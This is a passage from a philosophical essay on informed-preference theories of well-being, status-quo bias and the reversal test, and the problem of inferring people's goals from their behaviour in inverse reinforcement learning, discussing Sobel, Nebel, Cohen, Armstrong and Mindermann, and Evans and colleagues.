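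Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable. He grants that asking what the advisor wants for the actual person avoids confusing their interests. But he objects that nobody can grasp certain lives together, because knowing one changes how another appears. Suppose a woman could live happily in a remote village, never having heard of cities, or could become a foreign correspondent. An advisor who remembers reporting from fifty countries can't experience the village as the villager does, since the villager's ignorance is part of what her life is like.

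*Against Utilitarianism*, an online outline of Sobel's paper by the writer Gwern, distinguishes two ways an advisor might learn about these lives. A "serial" advisor lives them one after another and remembers them all, so her earlier lives affect how she experiences the later ones. An "amnesia" advisor forgets each life before starting the next. She can experience the village as the villager does, but the villager and the correspondent may disagree, and someone has to combine their verdicts. If the advisor gets all her memories back to do this, she faces the serial advisor's problem.

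Sobel also doubts that an advisor without human limits would value things as people do. Murphy (1999) quotes his remark that these limits "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, an evening with an old friend may be precious partly because there won't be many more.

*Against utilitarianism* collects several replies to Sobel's objections. Gwern argues that the objections assume an advisor who never makes a mistake, and that she can tolerate some gaps and contradictions if she only has to be roughly right. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives in pairs and using points to deal with ties and circular rankings. He thinks the result could be good enough without being precise, like a comparison of ice cream flavours. Anton Tupa argues that the advisor could judge a life from facts about it, without taking up its point of view. A reader of the outline adds that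 if some informed versions of a person would choose one life and others another, the two lives may not be comparable.

These replies weaken Sobel's objection. Nobody has to live every possible life to know that Lonnie should avoid the milk, and Ada-Plus can probably remember two drinks at once. But in harder cases, a points system needs a rule for awarding points, and an advisor who relies on descriptions will be influenced by their wording. If two lives are not comparable, the test doesn't determine which to choose.

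Railton anticipated part of the problem. We often know how a small change in someone's beliefs would affect her desires, so he suggests that we might reach the fully informed person through many small changes. He admits that this works only if the order of the changes makes no difference, which he calls a big "if". He also allows that A+ might find several sets of wants equally appealing, which would give A several equally good options. Such a tie is less troubling than one advisor recommending the village and another the newspaper, each convinced that the other is wrong.

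### Why the advisor's wishes should count

Rosati argues that even if a fully informed advisor were possible, she might be so different from the actual person that her wishes would have no authority. Norlin (1995), in *Review of "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good"*, reports Rosati's premise that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Suppose Ada learned that a being with her childhood memories and complete knowledge of a thousand other lives wanted her to give up the piano. She could reasonably ask why this being's wishes should matter to her.

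Railton's answer relies on psychology. When people wonder whether something they want is really good for them, they usually suspect that they know too little or haven't thought clearly. Learning that their informed selves would not want them to want it would normally strengthen that doubt. Railton allows that reason and logic may not require anyone to respond this way. So the advisor's authority depends on people responding this way, and Railton gives no argument that someone who doesn't is making an error.

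Beaulieu (1997) discusses another of Rosati's complaints, that the theory identifies people with their current motivations. People also have ideals about what kind of person to be, which may conflict with those motivations. A timid man might wish he were brave. Beaulieu replies that such ideals are part of a person's motivations, so the advisor can take them into account. This seems right, but the advisor must then weigh the man's timidity against his wish to be brave, and more information may not settle which should prevail.

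Someone has to decide which of the person's traits the advisor keeps, even if one tries to give her authority by preserving the person's loyalties and sense of humour and removing only ignorance. If Ada decides, she may choose an impatient advisor when the 100 is in front of her and a patient one the week before. If a philosopher chooses a patient advisor because he thinks a wise one would be patient, he is making a value judgment about patience.

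Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, raises related doubts about David, who is miserable in a foreign city. He wants to turn on the radio, which has only boring news, and doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. Would David-Plus want him to go to the festival? Zhuang thinks that each way of answering causes trouble for Railton:

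- If outsiders can't tell what David-Plus would want, they have to rely on whatever David thinks is good for him, and the account becomes circular.
- If they infer it from David's present love of music, his good depends on his state of mind.
- If they infer it from the tastes he would have after becoming fully informed, they haven't explained why music would benefit the actual David, who may feel nothing when he hears it.

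Railton can answer much of this. There can be a fact about what David-Plus would want even if nobody else knows it. David's present tastes are also facts about him, so David-Plus would know if David didn't enjoy music. But perhaps David could learn to love music after several dull evenings. David-Plus would then have to weigh those evenings against years of later enjoyment, and his answer would depend on how he weighted the present against the future, as it did for Ada.

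An advisor might also want something for a person that isn't good for them. Fanciullo points out that someone can prefer to suffer harm in another person's place without being irrational, and that their perfectly rational self might agree. Ada-Plus might want Ada to give a stranger a kidney even though this would leave Ada worse off. Telling Ada-Plus to consider only what is good for Ada would be circular, because her advice was supposed to define what is good for Ada.

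### Settling for better-informed preferences

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, rejects theories that require full information as untenable. He argues that a person is well off to the extent that she satisfies preferences she can form using accurate information and careful judgment. She may lack some information and be partly inconsistent. Fumagalli sets aside the objections of Sobel, Rosati and Loeb because they are aimed at more demanding theories, and he defends his own view against five other objections.

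**People have no inner rational agent.** Fumagalli agrees with Hausman and Beck that economists can identify informed preferences without supposing that people have an inner rational agent. He adds that satisfying these preferences tends to give people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs". This is easy to accept when the payoff is money, as it was for people who gave up a sure $10. But to calculate Ada's payoff, an economist must first decide whether next week's 120 counts as 120 or 84.

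**Critics say economists can't work out what people's informed preferences are**, because the evidence often fits several answers, for example about how much a person should save. Fumagalli replies that economists can start from choices that are consistent with each other, and add evidence from hypothetical choices, eye-tracking and tests of understanding. If the answers still vary, economists can sometimes give a range.

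Suppose an economist accepts any β from 0.7 to 1 for Ada. Next week's 120 is then worth between 84 and 120 today, so he can't say whether she should take the 100. If next week's reward were 150, it would be worth between 105 and 150, and he could say that she should wait. But with β at 0.7 she would wait anyway, so the only choices he can call mistakes are ones she would not make.

Fumagalli also accepts that working out people's informed preferences typically depends on evaluative assumptions about welfare. He attributes this to the word "welfare", which is both descriptive and evaluative. That is a fair defence of his theory against its rivals, but it means we can't expect the theory to avoid value judgments.

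**Preferring something doesn't make it good for you, however well informed you are.** Fumagalli replies that many cases are uncontroversial and that other theories of welfare also face disputed cases. Some economists treat preferences only as evidence of welfare, but he argues that they too need some idea of what welfare is. These arguments may justify using informed preferences in practice. However, people can agree about a case because they share a value judgment, and they don't agree about Ada's case.

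**"Preference" has several meanings.** Some economists use the word for a pattern of choices and others for a mental attitude. Fumagalli thinks different meanings can suit different purposes. But the meaning one picks can affect whether a choice gets called a bias or a preference. Ada prefers the 100 when she can have it now if "preference" means what she chooses, but if it means her considered opinion, she may prefer to wait even as she takes the 100.

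Some writers think economists should replace preferences with something more basic. Thoma looks to the desires from which people start deliberating, while others look to processes in the brain. Fumagalli replies that those desires may be vague, that theorists disagree about which ones are basic, and that very different brain processes can lead to equally beneficial choices. These are good reasons not to expect an easy replacement, but they don't show that a person's preferences are any more definite than her desires.

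Fumagalli's more modest theory largely avoids Sobel's problem, because nobody has to know every possible life. It also makes Rosati's less serious, since someone who has read the label on a bottle of poison is still recognisably herself. Velleman's problem remains, because the young smoker could form her preference after reading a printed warning or after spending a day on a cancer ward, and both would give her accurate information. Fumagalli says the amount of information needed may vary with the person and the choice, so someone has to decide how much is enough for the smoker.

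An economist who wants to report only facts could describe several advisors for Ada and what each would want. Their answers would conflict, and he would have to leave the conflict unresolved. To tell Ada that taking the 100 was a mistake, he has to choose one advisor for a reason, such as that enjoyment next week matters as much as enjoyment today. Ada can dispute that reason without denying anything the advisors know.

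## Whether the choice of ideal conditions is neutral

A philosopher who describes an ideal advisor has to decide what to improve about the actual person. Most philosophers add information and clear thinking and leave the rest alone. If they choose these improvements because the resulting advice sounds sensible, their own idea of what is sensible has shaped the test. The test can be neutral only if they have some other reason for choosing them.

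Suppose a tenant is attached to the status quo and prefers her office to a similar one across the street because it is already hers. Only an advisor who knows which office is hers can share this preference, so someone has to decide whether the advisor should know.

### Repairing a watch

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asks what reason anyone has to rely on improved desires instead of actual ones. Sobel (2009), in "Subjectivism and Idealization", retells Enoch's comparison with a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to replace the battery or clean the mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if your watch's reading determined the time, the watch would always be right, even with a dying battery, and you would have no such reason to repair it.

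Someone who believes that certain things are good for people regardless of what they want can treat desires as evidence of what is good, and can correct them as one repairs a watch to make it tell the right time. A subjectivist about welfare believes that things are good for a person because she wants them. Enoch sees no reason for the subjectivist to correct desires, since on this view they determine what is good.

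One possible reason for using improved desires is that actual desires give the wrong answers. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart, although the marriage would make her miserable. Enoch grants that improved desires fit our judgments about such cases better. But if that is the only reason for using them, the subjectivist is adjusting her theory to fit answers she reached by some other standard.

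Another possible reason is that people who are unsure whether something would be good for them often try to imagine it more fully. Enoch thinks they do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent truth to discover. He concedes that his objection is weaker against a subjectivist who openly proposes to revise how people think about value.

### An accurate picture of the option

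Sobel argued in 1994 that no advisor could take in every possible life, but here he defends idealisation against Enoch. He imagines a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each one, and vary the order in case the taste of toothpaste affects the first. They can do all this without knowing which flavour she will prefer, so they are helping her find out what each flavour is like rather than rigging the result.

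Sobel thinks full information does the same for other choices. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines, which is not the one she would get. A subjectivist who thinks it is good for people to get what they want therefore has a reason to count only desires based on an accurate understanding of the option. Sobel adds that anyone trying to rig the results would be unlikely to choose full information, because it is hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

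Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Another paper, *Normative Reasons*, compares value with colour. Even if colours depend on how things look to people, we can still specify the conditions under which looks count. For example, a ripe tomato is red although it looks black under a blue lamp. The paper also rejects Enoch's view that people assume an independent truth when they ordinarily talk about reasons. It argues that they assume only that people can get things wrong, which a subjectivist can also accept.

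The comparison shows that a subjectivist may set conditions, but it doesn't show which ones. People agree well enough about the right light for judging tomatoes, but not about whether someone comparing two offices should know which one is theirs.

Sobel's argument gives more guidance, but it doesn't settle that question either. Cleansing the palate helps a taster notice what is in the ice cream, whereas covering the label hides something she would otherwise know. The blind tests of New Coke, for example, hid which drink was the old one. An accurate picture of an option includes everything that matters about it, but we were trying to find out whether being the old drink matters.

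### Attachment that survives the facts

Nebel examines whether subjectivists can show that status-quo attachment is irrational. More information would remove this attachment in some cases. For example, a person may stay in a low-paid job because she knows what it is like but not what other jobs would be like. But experimenters have also found it in people who seemed to know as much about the alternatives as about the status quo. In those cases, there is little reason to think more information would change anyone's mind.

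A subjectivist could also require that the ideal advisor not know which option is the status quo. The attachment would then disappear, since nobody can prefer an option for being the current one without knowing that it is. Nebel objects that this assumes what the subjectivist needed to show. He compares it with the political philosopher John Rawls's method of asking which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own natural talents. Rawls recognised that he could justify hiding these facts only by claiming that they are morally irrelevant. Hiding the status quo requires a similar claim that it is irrelevant to rational preference.

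The added condition also fails to explain what is wrong with the attachment. Suppose someone would want less coffee if she knew all its effects. Her present desire is at fault because she lacks information, a fault that any desire can have. But if a philosopher stipulates that ideal advisors don't drink coffee, that doesn't explain why she should cut down.

### Looking for a value-free meaning of "arbitrary"

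Critics might object more generally that the status quo is often arbitrary, like the car colour that experimenters picked for their participants, so it seems irrational to base a preference on it. The philosopher Fabienne Peter criticises status-quo bias for this reason.

According to Derek Parfit, preferring one thing to another is arbitrary if no fact about the two things counts in favour of the preference. To apply this definition, one must already know which facts count in favour of a preference, so a critic who wants to avoid value judgments needs a different definition.

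Nebel tries to define arbitrariness without evaluative words, using David Lewis's idea that some properties are natural, meaning that they mark real divisions in nature, and others aren't. On this definition, a preference is arbitrary to the extent that it depends on an unnatural property. For example, philosophers call an emerald "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before the year 3000, or blue and someone observes it after that. Wanting to collect grue emeralds seems arbitrary, perhaps because "grue" lumps together things that don't belong together. Being on a Tuesday isn't a natural property either.

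Nebel's counterexample is Negative Nancy, whose greatest aim is to count negatively charged particles. She has no false beliefs about them, and she doesn't find counting them especially soothing or pleasant. Negative charge is about as natural as a property can be, so her aim passes the test. Yet it seems just as arbitrary as collecting grue emeralds.

The distinction between what exists now and what doesn't is nothing like "grue", so the critic can't show that it is arbitrary by replying that unnatural distinctions, unlike natural ones, are always arbitrary. Nor is it a problem that "now" depends on when someone is speaking, since "I" likewise depends on who is speaking, and it is not irrational to prefer something because it is better for me.

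A subjectivist might instead accept that Nancy's aim is rational. Nebel replies that the subjectivist would then have to accept attachment to the status quo as rational too. Someone might find it important to keep things as they are, just as Nancy finds it important to count particles.

"Arbitrary" can also describe how something began. Suppose that the legislators who first made Britain drive on the left had no reason to choose it over the right. A genie now offers to switch the country to the right without any expense or disruption. He will reverse the road signs, and drivers will wake up with vivid memories of driving on the right. Many people would say that the left's being the current side gives Parliament no reason to prefer it.

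The coin toss doesn't explain why they are right. If the legislators had chosen the left out of superstition instead, Parliament would have no better reason to keep it today. And a custom that began by accident may have become worth keeping. Nebel concludes that preferring the left seems arbitrary because nothing about driving on the left is worth preserving for its own sake. This is a value judgment, though a very plausible one.

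### Ignoring future Tuesdays

Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is a starker case of the same problem. He knows what pain is like and that the calendar could easily have been different. If he is irrational, as most people think, a preference can be informed and coherent but still irrational.

Sharon Street defends the possibility of "ideally coherent eccentrics", people with strange values who make no mistakes in reasoning from them. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* explains how Street adds details that make a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays seem saner. In Street's version, the man, called Indy, is still indifferent when Tuesday comes and feels detached from the pain, like a Buddhist monk on hot coals. He may not really suffer, so it makes sense for him to schedule painful operations for Tuesdays.

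The reply is that Indy may not care about Tuesdays at all. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. To find out what he cares about, we could offer him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, with a machine preventing him from becoming detached from the pain. Choosing Wednesday would show that he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chose Tuesday, he would no longer seem sane.

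This is a good objection to using Indy as the test case, but it doesn't apply to the man who would choose Tuesday. A determined defender of coherent eccentrics can still say that this man makes no error, however strange he seems.

Someone who defends coherent eccentrics can call the tenant's attachment to her own office a genuine preference if she knows the facts and her attitudes fit together, but must then say the same about the man who is indifferent to agony on future Tuesdays. Someone who thinks the man is irrational, because agony is just as bad on a Tuesday, is relying on a claim about agony. To criticise the tenant in the same way, he has to claim that already having an office is no reason to keep it. Nebel is arguing against subjectivists who hope to criticise the tenant without making any such claim.

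### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) offer a practical way to detect irrational attachment to the status quo in judgments about what would be good overall. In one experiment they discuss, students received either a mug or a large chocolate bar as payment, and about 90 percent kept what they had been given when offered a swap. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may have grown fond of what they received, which need not be an error.

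Bostrom and Ord's main example is a safe technology that would make people more intelligent. Some critics expect it to do more harm than good, for instance because people might become bored more easily or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask these critics whether it would be good to make people slightly less intelligent. Most would probably say no, which commits them to thinking that the present level of intelligence is better than the levels just above and below it. That would be a surprising coincidence, so Bostrom and Ord ask the critics to explain it. If they can't, we have reason to suspect bias.

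Nebel extends the test from judgments of this kind to preferences in general. Ordinary reasons for keeping things as they are, such as the cost of switching, would pass. Explanations that would normally fail include how long something has existed, the money already spent on it, and the greater weight people give to losses.

The test is useful because people can easily find objections to a change without noticing that the same objections would support a change in the other direction. Someone who opposes greater intelligence only because it causes boredom should welcome a little less intelligence. But failing the test is evidence of irrationality, not proof, since a person may have a good reason and be unable to think of it. The test is also hard to apply when a change has no opposite. An heir who keeps her great-uncle's municipal bonds could have switched to shares or treasury bills, but neither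 switch has an obvious opposite.

A deeper limitation is that someone must decide which explanations are good enough. Suppose that a small rise in intelligence would bring benefits of 10 and harms of 8, and that a small fall would bring benefits of 8 and harms of 10. A critic who counts losses double values the rise at 10 − 2 × 8 = −6 and the fall at 8 − 2 × 10 = −12, so she can explain why she opposes both changes. Anyone who rejects her explanation must hold that losses shouldn't count double. Bostrom and Ord assume that large enough gains make up for losses, which amounts to choosing the error model of loss aversion before running the test.

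### Keeping the statue we have

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that the existence of a valuable thing can itself be a reason to keep it. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it.

Suppose a museum can have a slightly finer statue only by destroying a fine one it already owns. According to Cohen, a curator who happily made the exchange would be treating the old statue as a mere container for beauty, caring about how much beauty there was and not about this particular statue. Nebel compares the biblical story of Job, who loses his children and later receives ten more. Even if the second family were as good as the first, Job would have reason to wish he had never lost the first.

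Cohen also thought that people can value a thing because of its special relation to them, and that we must accept some things as given instead of trying to control everything. His conservatism allows that a much better replacement may be worth the loss, and it doesn't protect injustice, since it applies only to things that have value.

If Cohen is right, many people who seemed to fail the reversal test can pass it. Nebel points out that making people either more or less intelligent could damage existing ways of life. That is a reason to oppose both changes, though the benefits of greater intelligence might outweigh it. Cohen's view also gives some support to loss aversion, because losing a valuable thing would be worse than failing to gain another of equal value.

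The simple model of status-quo attachment shows how a bias could be partly correct. Suppose the old statue is worth 50, the new one is worth 55, and the curator gives the old one a bonus of 10 for being there already. He keeps it, because 60 is more than 55. Now suppose the old statue's existence justifies a bonus of only 3. Then the other 7 points are an error, and he ought to accept the new statue, because 55 is more than 53. But if the new statue were worth only 52, he would be right to keep the old one, and a curator who gave it no bonus would be wrong to replace it. So on Cohen's view, people can be too little attached to the status quo as well as too much. The preference model leaves out this possibility, because it counts the bonus only if the chooser happens to have it.

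These numbers are invented, and no one could learn from a record of the curator's choices that the right bonus was 3. To set the bonus, one would have to judge how much a statue's survival matters.

Cohen's principle gives less support to the choices in the experiments. Nobody has reason to mourn a ten-dollar note after exchanging it for another, because money is valuable only for what it can buy. The same is true of municipal bonds and retirement contributions. Nebel doubts that even the original Coca-Cola was valuable for its own sake, though some people might regard it as part of their culture.

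### Which things deserve to survive

Philosophers who share Cohen's intuition disagree about how far it extends. Nebel (2021) argues in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* that Cohen's principle covers too much. A pleasant sensation is valuable for its own sake, but you would have no reason to keep it if you could replace it with a slightly better one. The principle also has trouble with lost things. Suppose we had a forgery of the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* and could recover the original only by destroying the forgery. If the forgery had some value of its own, Cohen's principle would give us a reason to keep it and none to recover the original.

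Samuel Scheffler holds that we have reason to keep a valuable thing because we value it, and valuing something involves being attached to it. Nebel would base this reason on concern for things that can themselves fare well or badly. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, begins with the observation that people become attached to things, including some of no particular value, and that losing them is painful. Quigley defends a moderate tendency to form such attachments because this tendency helps people to be content. Someone who was always ready to exchange their spouse for a slightly better one, for example, would probably have a worse life.

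These accounts give different answers about ordinary objects:

| Account | What there is reason to keep | A fine statue that nobody cares about | A plain mug that its owner has grown fond of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's main principle | Existing things that are valuable for their own sake | Yes | No, if it is only useful |
| Scheffler | Valuable things that we value | No | Only if it is worth valuing for its own sake |
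| Nebel | Valuable things that can fare well or badly | Only if a statue can fare well or badly | Probably not |
| Quigley | Things that people are attached to | No | Yes, within limits |

Some of Cohen's cases may not need a special principle. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that historical significance can add to a thing's value. If the old statue's history makes it worth 56 rather than 50, then the new statue, at 55, was never better. The curator's bonus would then be a rough estimate of value that the original figures left out.

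If an economist discovers that the owner is fond of her mug and would be sad to lose it, he could include that sadness in her welfare without accepting any of these accounts. But if she would keep the mug even when a better one would make her happier overall, he has to decide whether her fondness is a further reason to keep it.

### Preferring what one is stuck with

Respecting attachment to the status quo can also be dangerous. Amartya Sen describes people such as "the dominated housewife", who may come to want only what their circumstances allow. If she prefers her life to a freer one, few people would conclude that the life she has is better for her.

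The philosopher Dale Dorsey proposed a principle that would exclude such preferences without judging the lives themselves. Under this principle, whether one outcome is better for a person than another doesn't depend on which is more likely. Dorsey also applies it to Erin, who wanted to be a great dancer, failed repeatedly, and trained herself to prefer painting. She prefers painting only because it is the life she can expect, so the principle implies that her new preference doesn't make painting better for her.

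Nebel thinks the principle excludes too much. If switching to the metric system would be bad for the United States because of the expense, that is true only because the country now uses a different system. The principle would also require people to ignore their actual attachments when they compare lives. Someone who loves philosophy and has no athletic ambition could become a great basketball player only by becoming a very different person, and it isn't clear why she should judge that life as if what she loves now didn't count.

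Nebel instead looks at what people prefer. Domination is bad for the housewife, so she has reason not to want it, and her preference for it is irrational. A painter's life is good, and Erin may now have some reason to keep it, though perhaps not enough if she learns that she could succeed as a dancer after all.

This treats the two women differently even though both have adapted to what they expected to get. If it is right, "status-quo bias" does not name a single kind of error. The same degree of attachment to what one has may be a mistake when it concerns bonds, partly justified when it concerns a statue, and harmful to someone living under another person's control. Someone who defends coherent eccentrics could instead call every informed and coherent attachment a preference, whether or not its object is worth keeping. But that defender would have to accept the housewife's preference on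 the same terms as the tenant's, and explain why a person's own attitudes should have that much authority.

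## Inferring preferences from behaviour alone

Nebel decides whether an attachment is a mistake partly by asking whether its object is worth keeping. A researcher who wants to avoid such judgments might hope to use data instead. Economists usually see only a few of a person's choices, but if they could see all of them, perhaps only one account of what she wants would fit them.

Computer scientists have studied whether preferences can be inferred from behaviour alone because they want machines to learn people's goals by observing them. In reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a machine a score, called a reward, for each thing it might do, and the machine learns to act in ways that score highly. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes someone's actions and estimates which reward that person is pursuing.

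Most of these methods assume that people do what is best for their goals, apart from random slips. But loss aversion and present bias are not random. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that a machine that assumes nothing about how rational someone is can learn nothing about her goals, even if it knows what she would do in every possible situation.

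### Policy, planner and reward

The proof uses three terms:

- A person's **policy** is a complete list of what she does in each situation, including situations she will never face.
- Her **reward** is a number from −1 to 1 for each action in each situation, which measures how well the action serves her goals.
- Her **planner** is the procedure that turns her reward into a policy. A perfect planner finds the policy that earns the most reward. A biased one might count losses double or look only one step ahead.

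A planner and a reward fit a policy if the planner produces that policy when given that reward. The theorem is that for any policy and any reward, there is a planner that, together with that reward, fits the policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

Suppose Clara always refuses a bet with an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100. Her goal might be to get rich, to stay safe or to own as many umbrellas as possible. Her behaviour is consistent with all three if her planner, the rule that turns her goals into choices, leads her to refuse the bet whatever her goal is. The umbrella goal is implausible, but her behaviour alone doesn't rule it out.

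Watching someone in new situations often tells us more about what they want. If a man always eats at the café next door, he may like the food or dislike walking, and we could find out which by watching him in another town. But the theorem still holds however many situations we observe, because a policy already includes what the person would do in all of them.

A machine built to help Clara would therefore have to guess what she prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly it could do. Whatever the machine does, its result will fall short of the best one under some possible reward, by at least half the largest shortfall that any course of action could produce under any reward.

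The first premise of the three-premise argument was that both an error model and a preference model fit the choices in our three patterns. The theorem extends this premise to all behaviour.

### Five accounts of one refusal

One might reply that a planner that ignores its goal is too contrived to take seriously. But there are three absurd ways to split a policy into planner and reward that are very simple to state. The person could be a perfect maximiser of doing exactly what she does, a perfect minimiser of the opposite reward, or a creature with no goals that simply acts this way. Here they are for Clara, with the two models of loss aversion for comparison:

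| Account of Clara | Her reward | Her planner | What refusing the toss does for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error model | Money | Picks the best option, but counts losses double | Leaves her 25 worse off on average |
| Preference model | Money, with losses counted double | Picks the best option | Saves her from a bet worth −25 |
| Perfect maximiser | 1 for refusing, 0 for accepting | Picks the highest reward | Gets her the best possible result |
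| Perfect minimiser | −1 for refusing, 0 for accepting | Picks the lowest reward | Gets her the worst possible result |
| No goals | 0 for everything | Refuses, whatever the reward | Nothing, good or bad |

All five predict that Clara will refuse. The perfect minimiser consistently gets everything wrong. The creature with no goals can't make a mistake, because nothing it does can go well or badly for it.

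### Why the simplest explanation may not help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Their argument that simplicity doesn't rule out the three absurd splits goes like this:

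1. Take the simplest planner and reward that fit Clara's policy.
2. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy. A program for the policy therefore needs only one more instruction.
3. A few further instructions turn the policy into any of the three absurd splits. For example, "give 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else" produces the perfect maximiser's reward.
4. So each absurd split is at most slightly longer than the simplest one.

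Any split also has an opposite that is about equally simple. If Clara wants money and counts losses double, we can reverse her reward, so that she wants to lose money, and have the planner reverse it again before using it. She then behaves exactly as before.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results on the assumption that the programming language can express steps such as "reverse the reward" briefly. Someone could design a language in which a sensible account of Clara is a single symbol and every other account takes pages, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language that would rule this out. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that the problem remains if we count a program's running time as well as its length, though they need an extra assumption for two of the three splits.

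To show that simplicity would mislead us, they also need to show that the split people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. They call this a conjecture and argue for it informally. A reasonable split has to include the size of every bias in someone's planner, including how it varies between goods. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, both between cultures and within them, as Slovic and Tversky found with Allais's gambles. So choosing one reasonable split seems to require information that isn't in the policy. Finally, people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple recipe for extracting goals from behaviour.

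These are good reasons to think that a reasonable split is complex, but they don't show that it is more complex than the alternatives, as the conjecture claims. Clara's policy is itself very complex. If her brain really does pursue goals by a biased procedure, describing the goals and the procedure may be the shortest way to describe what she does. Each absurd split would then have to contain that description and add a little to it. Even a small addition can matter, because the usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves a theory's probability for each extra binary digit, so twenty extra digits would make it about a million times less likely. If the conjecture is false, simplicity could still rule out the absurd splits.

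It would be less useful for choosing between the first two rows of the table. Both contain the instruction "count losses double", which is in the planner in one row and in the reward in the other, and moving an instruction hardly changes a program's length. Even if one version were three digits shorter, that would be an odd reason to advise Clara to take the bet.

### Hume's gap or ordinary induction

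Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that nobody can deduce from observation. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share some such assumptions. They compare the theorem to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone, with behaviour as the "is" and the person's reward as the "ought".

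The comparison is doubtful, because what Clara wants is a fact about Clara. "Clara hates losing" is as much a report as "Clara hates olives". Dietrich and List (2012) argue in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that preferences and beliefs are real phenomena, on a par with electrons, rather than shorthand for patterns of behaviour. If so, someone who infers a preference from behaviour is inferring an unobserved fact from observed ones, which scientists do all the time.

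Physicists also have to reject absurd theories that fit every observation, such as the theory that the universe began empty and its only law is a list of everything that has happened since. No one can prove from past sunrises that the sun will rise tomorrow without assuming that the future will resemble the past. These assumptions go beyond what people have observed, but they are not claims about what is good, bad or reasonable to want. The assumption that Clara is not a perfect minimiser could be a factual hypothesis of the same kind, in which case calling it "normative" would be misleading.

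The best case for the evaluative reading starts from Armstrong and Mindermann's purpose in finding a person's reward, which is to have a machine promote it. A machine that puts Clara's dread of losing in her reward will protect her from bets, while one that puts it in her planner will try to talk her into them. As with the imagined circuit behind present bias, we could know everything about how her brain produces the dread and still not know which machine is right. If there are no more facts to discover, the answer can't be a hypothesis about a hidden fact, and we seem to need a view about which parts of Clara to help and which to correct.

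Someone who believes in real preferences could reply that there is a further fact about which of Clara's brain states are desires. Perhaps psychologists will discover what desires are, as chemists discovered what water is. That discovery would show whether Clara really wants to avoid losses, but not whether getting what she wants is good for her. There may also be no such fact. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the assumption that people even approximately maximise a reward, because they may have values that they can't measure on a single scale and may construct some preferences only when they need them.

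Each reading seems right about some assumptions. Ruling out umbrellas and perfect minimisers looks like ordinary scientific inference. Deciding whether an informed person's dread of losing is one of her goals looks evaluative, at least when the answer is meant to determine how to help her. Neither kind of assumption follows from behaviour, so the theorem treats them alike. It therefore doesn't prove P3, which is about all non-evaluative facts, not only facts about behaviour.

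### Words and mechanisms

Asking Clara about her preferences only gives us more behaviour to interpret, because her answer is also an action and already part of her policy. If she says "I hate losing", she could still be a perfect minimiser who wants to take the bet and to tell everyone that she loves risk, and fails at both. To use her words as evidence, we have to assume that people usually mean what they say. This factual assumption is plausible, though it has exceptions, such as when someone thanks an aunt for a jumper they dislike.

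Looking inside the person may help more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let her opponent, Bob, beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She would do so if she wanted to win money and relied on the odds, which favour her. She would also do so if she were attracted to Bob, wanted to flatter him by letting him win, and had concluded from his confidence that he had the better hand.

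If she were a computer program, we could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is more than half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is less than half. Reading the code would distinguish the two motives only if we knew that the part labelled "chance of winning" represented her chance of winning. Brains have no labels, so someone would have to work out what each part represents.

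The two motives differ in the information she uses and in what she is trying to bring about. The error and preference models of Clara need not differ in either way. Both could describe the same process, which registers a possible loss, doubles it and then compares the options. As Zhu said of brain data, we could observe the process and still not know which part of it measures her welfare.

### Building the bias into the model

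A more practical approach is to assume in advance which biases people have. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and impatience all at once. In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route but goes into a donut shop on the way. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop.

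The program allows for hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose, with invented numbers, that k is 1, the donut is worth 10 and the café meal is worth 20. When Alice sets out, the donut is three steps away and the café six. The donut is worth 10/4 = 2.5 and the meal 20/7, or about 2.9, so she heads for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donut is worth 10 and the meal, now three steps away, is worth 20/4 = 5, so she eats the donut. Evans and colleagues call Alice "naive" because she didn't foresee this. Beth, whom they call "sophisticated", expects to give in, so she stays away from the shop.

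In another example, someone chose donuts on two trips out of three. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café. A program that assumed no inconsistency would have inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café trip as a random slip.

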